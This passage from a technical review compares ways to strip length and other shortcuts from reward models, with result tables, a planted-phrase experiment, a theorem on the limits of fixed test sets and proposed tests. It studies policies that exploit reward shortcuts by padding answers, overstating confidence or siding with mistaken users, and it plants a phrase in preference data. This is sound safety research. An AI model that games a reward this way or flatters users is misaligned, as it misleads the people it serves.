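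Li and colleagues compared their own method, DIR, with Shen and colleagues' product of experts, Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent method and a length penalty. DIR attaches a small classifier to the reward model. The classifier receives the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers and predicts whether the preferred one is longer. It trains to predict this as well as it can, while the reward model trains to remove the information the classifier relies on. For each pair, the reward model's loss is in effect

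−log σ(Dm) + λ · [log q(b) − average of log q(b′) over the batch].

Here b is the pair's length label ("preferred answer longer" or "shorter"), q is the probability the classifier gives a label for this pair, and b′ ranges over the length labels of all pairs in the batch. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half the batch. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the bracket equals 1.1. If it can only guess, giving each label 50%, the bracket is zero.

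The classifier resembles a bias-only model built from a named feature, because someone has to choose length as the target. But DIR never combines the classifier's output with the preference score, so it isn't a product of experts. The goal of DIR is a score that contains no information about length. In the worked example, if quality and length are normally distributed, that score is again 1.0 × quality − 0.6 × length.

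The reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on about 80,000 pairs published by Skywork. Each then supplied the reward for PPO training on 20,000 prompts. The table gives results for policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first column is the average score on nine tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction-following. The second is the same average without TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, calculated from the published scores. The last is a length-controlled win rate against a version of GPT-4.

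| Reward used in PPO | Nine tests | Without TriviaQA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8% | 66.6% | – |
| Skywork's own reward model, not debiased | 63.3% | 65.1% | 13.2% |
| Length penalty | 61.4% | 63.1% | – |
| Bu and colleagues | 63.9% | 65.4% | 10.6% |
| Product of experts | 63.1% | 65.0% | 11.4% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 67.5% | 19.7% |

DIR did best, but about three-quarters of its gain over the starting policy came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The reward model without debiasing also raised TriviaQA accuracy, to 49.0%. On the other eight tests, DIR's policy averaged 0.9 points above the starting policy, and the product of experts' policy averaged 1.6 points below it. The product of experts did better when PPO started from a Llama 3 model that had never been trained on preferences. It came second there with 57.9%, compared with 59.3% for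 DIR and 55.7% before PPO. From both starting policies, the product of experts had a lower length-controlled win rate than the reward model without debiasing.

This experiment is weak evidence against small bias-only models with noisy input. Li and colleagues describe Shen and colleagues' method as an extra output on the reward model that predicts a length score. That description fits *ODIN* better, since Shen and colleagues trained a separate small network on noisy input. If Li and colleagues built the baseline as they describe it, they tested a different bias-only model from Shen and colleagues'.

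The dataset also suited a product of experts poorly, because its preferred answers were shorter on average. Prompt and preferred answer together averaged 623 tokens, against 707 for prompt and rejected answer. A length-only model fitted to these labels would probably learn to favor shorter answers, and subtracting that preference would push the main model toward longer ones. Yet the ordinary reward model, trained on the same labels, gave scores that correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench. The correlation may come from the pretrained language model, or longer answers may be better on that benchmark. Either way, a bias-only model that learns from the labels can't capture a preference the labels don't contain. DIR avoids this problem by targeting length directly, though it lowered the correlation only to 0.47.

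Results at different values of the strength setting λ show how much the choice of benchmark matters. These are DIR's results on RM-Bench, where style is a misleading cue in the hard condition.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The stronger setting gained 16.5 points on hard pairs but lost 14 on easy pairs and 2.3 on pairs where both answers had the same style, so the average over the three conditions stayed at about 70%. The loss on same-style pairs suggests that this setting also removed some of the quality signal. A developer who looked only at hard pairs would still choose it. Li and colleagues also report a large drop on RewardBench, which they call over-correction. They used λ = 1 in their main experiments.

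### A planted phrase

Li and colleagues also planted a shortcut by putting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of one answer in 40% of the pairs in a human preference dataset. The answer with the phrase was the preferred one in 70% of those pairs. At test time, they added the phrase to rejected answers. An ordinary reward model chose the right answer in 82.6% of these test pairs, and a model trained with DIR to ignore the phrase did so in 88.6%.

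DIR also raised accuracy, from 84.8% to 89.1%, in control runs where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers and so didn't predict which was preferred. Most of the improvement may therefore come from some general effect of the extra loss rather than from removing the shortcut. The test also can't show whether a reward model ignores the phrase or penalises it. The phrase is always on the wrong answer, so penalising it raises the score even more than ignoring it.

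DIR removed each shortcut less completely when it targeted both length and the phrase than when it targeted one alone. The combined version scored 84.4% on the phrase test, four points below the version that targeted only the phrase. Its correlation with length was 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the version that targeted only length and 0.48 for ordinary training. It still had the best overall RM-Bench score of the three reward models compared, so targeting both was probably worthwhile.

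### Choosing among lengthened solutions

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison for models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Their method, CoLD, trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model beside a second model of 0.5 billion parameters, which reads noisy input. Its bias model is therefore of the same kind as Shen and colleagues'. The removal differs. Extra terms in the loss push the second model's output towards length and the main model's away from it, and the developer keeps the second model after training. The final score of a step is

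r · s − c · s − α · length = (r − c) · s − α · length,

where r is the main model's score between 0 and 1, s is the second model's output squeezed into the same range, and c and α are settings. With c at 1.1, the value that worked best for one of the three solvers, r − c is always negative. A higher reading from the second model then always lowers the score.

For each problem, the reward model picked one of 16 candidate solutions. Eight came from a language model, and the other eight were longer copies with the same meaning, made by repeating each step or having DeepSeek reword it at greater length. In a manual check of 300 expanded passages, 95.3% kept their meaning. The table gives accuracy averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, with the average length of the chosen solution in parentheses. Each column is for a different language model writing the solutions.

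| Method | Llama 3 70B | MetaMath 7B | MuggleMath 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% (440) | 48.2% (445) | 44.8% (350) |
| Length penalty | 58.2% (398) | 48.4% (381) | 44.7% (328) |
| Product of experts | 59.2% (369) | 46.3% (391) | 43.9% (320) |
| Bu and colleagues | 57.6% (480) | 43.8% (498) | 40.9% (418) |
| Huang and colleagues | 54.3% (445) | 41.2% (431) | 37.1% (391) |
| CoLD without the length term | 60.7% (366) | 48.8% (421) | 45.5% (330) |
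| CoLD | 61.5% (258) | 49.3% (308) | 45.9% (276) |

(The paper prints 47.2% for Huang and colleagues' method with Llama, but the two scores behind it average 54.3%.)

The test favours methods that subtract length outright. A longer copy is as correct as the original, so a reward model can choose shorter solutions half the time without losing accuracy. Methods designed for whole answers may also work badly on single steps. For example, Huang and colleagues' calibration assumes that quality doesn't vary with length, which is false for very short steps.

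The most useful comparison is between the product of experts and CoLD without its length term, because both train a small network on noisy input jointly with the main model. CoLD was 1.5 to 2.5 points more accurate with all three solvers, and its chosen solutions were about as long or slightly longer. Because the bias models are similar, the difference probably comes from the method of removal: multiplying the scores instead of adding them, the correlation terms, and keeping the second model. This experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

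Zheng and colleagues also test the noise with everything else fixed, which Shen and colleagues' paper does not. They add random amounts to tokens' vocabulary numbers, so that each token can turn into another up to five places away. Neighbouring numbers usually stand for unrelated word fragments. If the noise differs from token to token, it is heavy, changing about 88% of tokens at this setting.

| Largest shift | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
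|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 47.2% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 73.1% |
| 15 | 48.8% | 73.5% |

Adding noise raised the score by about two points, which is only about ten problems on MATH500. The amount of noise made little difference, as expected if a shift of five had already made the text nearly unreadable. The lower score without noise is consistent with over-stripping, since a second model that can read the steps can learn which are correct.

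Over-stripping is easier to see with a larger length term. At α = 0.1, a thousand times the usual setting, the average length of the solutions chosen from Llama's candidates fell from 258 to 200, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 53.7%. For MetaMath, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 35.3%. Choosing originals over padded copies does not lower accuracy, so these losses must come from choosing short wrong solutions over longer correct ones.

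### Why a test set can't settle the matter

The product of experts improved accuracy with Llama's solutions and lowered it with the other two solvers' solutions, although the scoring method was the same. The length penalty in Li and colleagues' experiment also had mixed results. The nine-test average fell by 1.5 points when training started from one policy and rose by 0.9 when it started from the other. Lamparth and colleagues explain how this can happen and prove that no score on a fixed test set can rule it out.

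A correction is classified by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measuring the change in true quality and any change in shortcuts that the correction didn't target.

| True quality | Other shortcuts stay put | Another shortcut shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

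Any shift counts, including a fall in the other shortcut. A separate label covers corrections whose outcome depends on the dataset used to estimate them. This label would apply to a bias-only model that removes a shortcut when trained on one set of labels but causes substitution when trained on another.

The proof constructs four cases with the same test set, the same rewards and the same correction, and changes only the starting policy. A small version shows the idea. Suppose the reward is

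1.0 × quality + 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence,

where only quality matters to users, and the correction removes the length term exactly. Measure each feature in standard deviations across the starting policy's answers, and assume normal distributions. The best policy then shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β at 0.5, removing the length term changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and average quality by minus its own correlation with length.

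| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (−0.4), equally confident | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| Worse (−0.4), less confident (−0.4) | +0.4 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| Better (+0.4), less confident (−0.4) | +0.4 | −0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| Better (+0.4), equally confident | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

The test answers don't come from the trained policies, so they are the same in all four cases, as is every statistic computed from them, including accuracy, correlation with length and accuracy on style-matched pairs. Adding the true quality of each answer doesn't help, because that is also the same in all four. A larger or better-balanced test set has the same limitation if its answers also come from elsewhere.

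In the last row, the correction removed a real shortcut by exactly the right amount, and quality still fell. The length bonus had pushed the policy towards its longer answers, which happened to be its better ones. A drop in quality after policy training therefore doesn't prove over-stripping. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at several strengths. If quality recovers at partial strength, the full correction was too strong; if not, the correction is removing something useful.

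Halving all of a reward model's scores leaves every ranking unchanged but affects policy training exactly as doubling β would. A main model trained in a product with a bias-only model can have smaller score gaps than an ordinary reward model, because the bias-only model supplies part of each gap. With β fixed, a policy trained on it then drifts less from the starting model, and its answers grow less even if the reward model's relative preference for length is unchanged. Comparisons between bias-only models should therefore use policies that have drifted equally far.

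A second theorem shows how to solve this problem. If the evaluation includes answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, the developer can measure how much quality and each of the other shortcuts changed, and those changes determine the label by definition. In practice, this requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of shortcuts to check, and the evaluation can miss changes in shortcuts that aren't on the list.

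### Shorter answers, more confidence, more errors

Lamparth and colleagues produced a harmful substitution in ordinary policy training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted λ from each score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

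| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |

(The third measure is the probability that the policy states more confidence on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, so 0.5 would be useless.)

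Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. The policy's tendency to give in to a user who disagreed didn't change either. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage.

The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages phrases like "I'm not certain, but". Reward models also already tend to favour confident answers. This fits the rise in confidence, but it is less clear that confidence explains the 15-point fall in accuracy. A policy penalised for length might also skip the recall or reasoning that leads to a right answer. The experiment used a penalty rather than a bias-only model, but the result is relevant to any method that leaves the main model with a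 negative weight on length, as the product of experts does in the worked example.

Length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. Telling someone they were wrong seems to take more explaining. A main model that penalises length could therefore favour agreement even if it doesn't reward agreement directly.

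### Re-tests and a survey

The same paper re-tests two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. Huang and colleagues' length calibration looked excellent when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

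Among answers to the same prompt, however, the corrected reward models still had a length bias. On AlpacaEval, the four strongest models now preferred shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models preferred longer answers, the four strongest more so than before the correction. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points in one case. *ODIN*'s pooled correlation was similarly misleading about length bias among answers to the same prompt.

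The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. It did better, improving results for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this is partly a test of their own method.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one reported or re-tested setting. Twelve others trained or selected policies and reported better quality, but didn't report enough about other shortcuts to distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one. The remaining 13 didn't measure how a policy's quality changed. None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence after training.

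Shen and colleagues' product of experts isn't among the five cases where quality fell, but it wasn't shown to be free of problems either. The study tracked length as the shortcut, and its annotators' judgments of quality differed from the GPT-J reward model's scores. The results are consistent with a clean success, a contaminated success or, if GPT-J's scores were right, a harmful substitution.

### Tracing a loss to its training pairs

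When a correction removes something useful, a developer needs to know which training pairs caused the damage. Damage from a small class of pairs is easier to repair than damage spread through the data, because the developer can treat those pairs differently and leave the rest of the correction in place. Susceptibilities, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if some of its training data counted slightly more or less, may help identify the pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) apply them to debiasing reward models in *Patterning in Practice*.

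A frozen bias-only model would allow a cruder check. The developer knows Db for every training pair, and can calculate how hard the pair pushes the main model with Db and without it:

(1 − σ(Dm + Db)) / (1 − σ(Dm)).

Suppose this ratio averages 0.8 across the dataset but 0.3 on pairs where a safe refusal beat a dangerous answer. Then the bias-only model has probably learned to recognise safe refusals. The developer could set Db to zero for those pairs, but the reward model could then learn any shortcuts they contain. This check is harder with joint training because Db keeps changing.

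### Tests that would separate the three kinds

A fair comparison would use the same main model, dataset and training rule throughout and change only the bias-only model. Preferably, the rule would freeze the bias-only model and simply add its score to the main model's. The comparison would include a formula based on length and formatting, a small network, and a network given noisy or truncated input. Several tests could then show what each one removed.

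The easiest check is to measure the bias-only model's accuracy on pairs matched for length and formatting. A formula built from those features scores 50% by construction. A network should also score 50% if noise hides everything but length. If a small network scores 70%, it has learned something besides length and formatting, and the developer needs to find out what. Zheng and colleagues offer attention maps and one worked problem in which their second model gave similar scores to a correct and an incorrect step. Accuracy over a whole matched set would have been stronger evidence.

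Developers can use controlled edits to distinguish an unlisted shortcut from a quality signal, which they can't do with matched accuracy. The developer takes an answer, changes one thing, and records how much each model's score changes. Adding padding, bold text or flattery should change only the bias-only model's score, while deleting an installation step or reversing a fact should change only the main model's. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data provides the baseline. If deleting a step lowers an answer's score by 2.0 points under the ordinary model and 0.5 under the main model, the main model has lost three-quarters of the signal. The developer can then test other content edits to see whether the main model's scores have merely shrunk overall.

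A developer who plants a shortcut knows how much of it to remove. In Li and colleagues' experiment, answers with the planted phrase were preferred 70% of the time, a log-odds of 0.85. Since the researchers placed the phrase without regard to quality, an ideal bias-only model would add 0.85 to the score of an answer containing it, and the main model would add nothing. The test should add the phrase to both preferred and rejected answers, so that a penalty is as easy to detect as a leftover preference.

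The location and type of the planted feature also matter. A formula misses any phrase that isn't on its list, while a small network should find it easily. A network given truncated answers finds a phrase at the start but misses one at the end. Heavy noise hides the phrase in either place. The developer could also plant a quality signal by deleting a necessary step from copies of some answers and labelling the complete versions as preferred. A bias-only model that learns to detect the missing step will cause over-stripping.

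Policy training takes the most resources of any test, but it is the only one that can detect substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two starting policies from different model families and measuring length, confidence and agreement as well as quality. This comparison should also measure completeness and formatting, and it should measure agreement separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. With a length formula, the policy may start to agree more with mistaken users, because the formula leaves that preference in the main model and any leftover length penalty adds to it. With a capable small network, the policy is more likely to leave out steps or agree less with users who are right.
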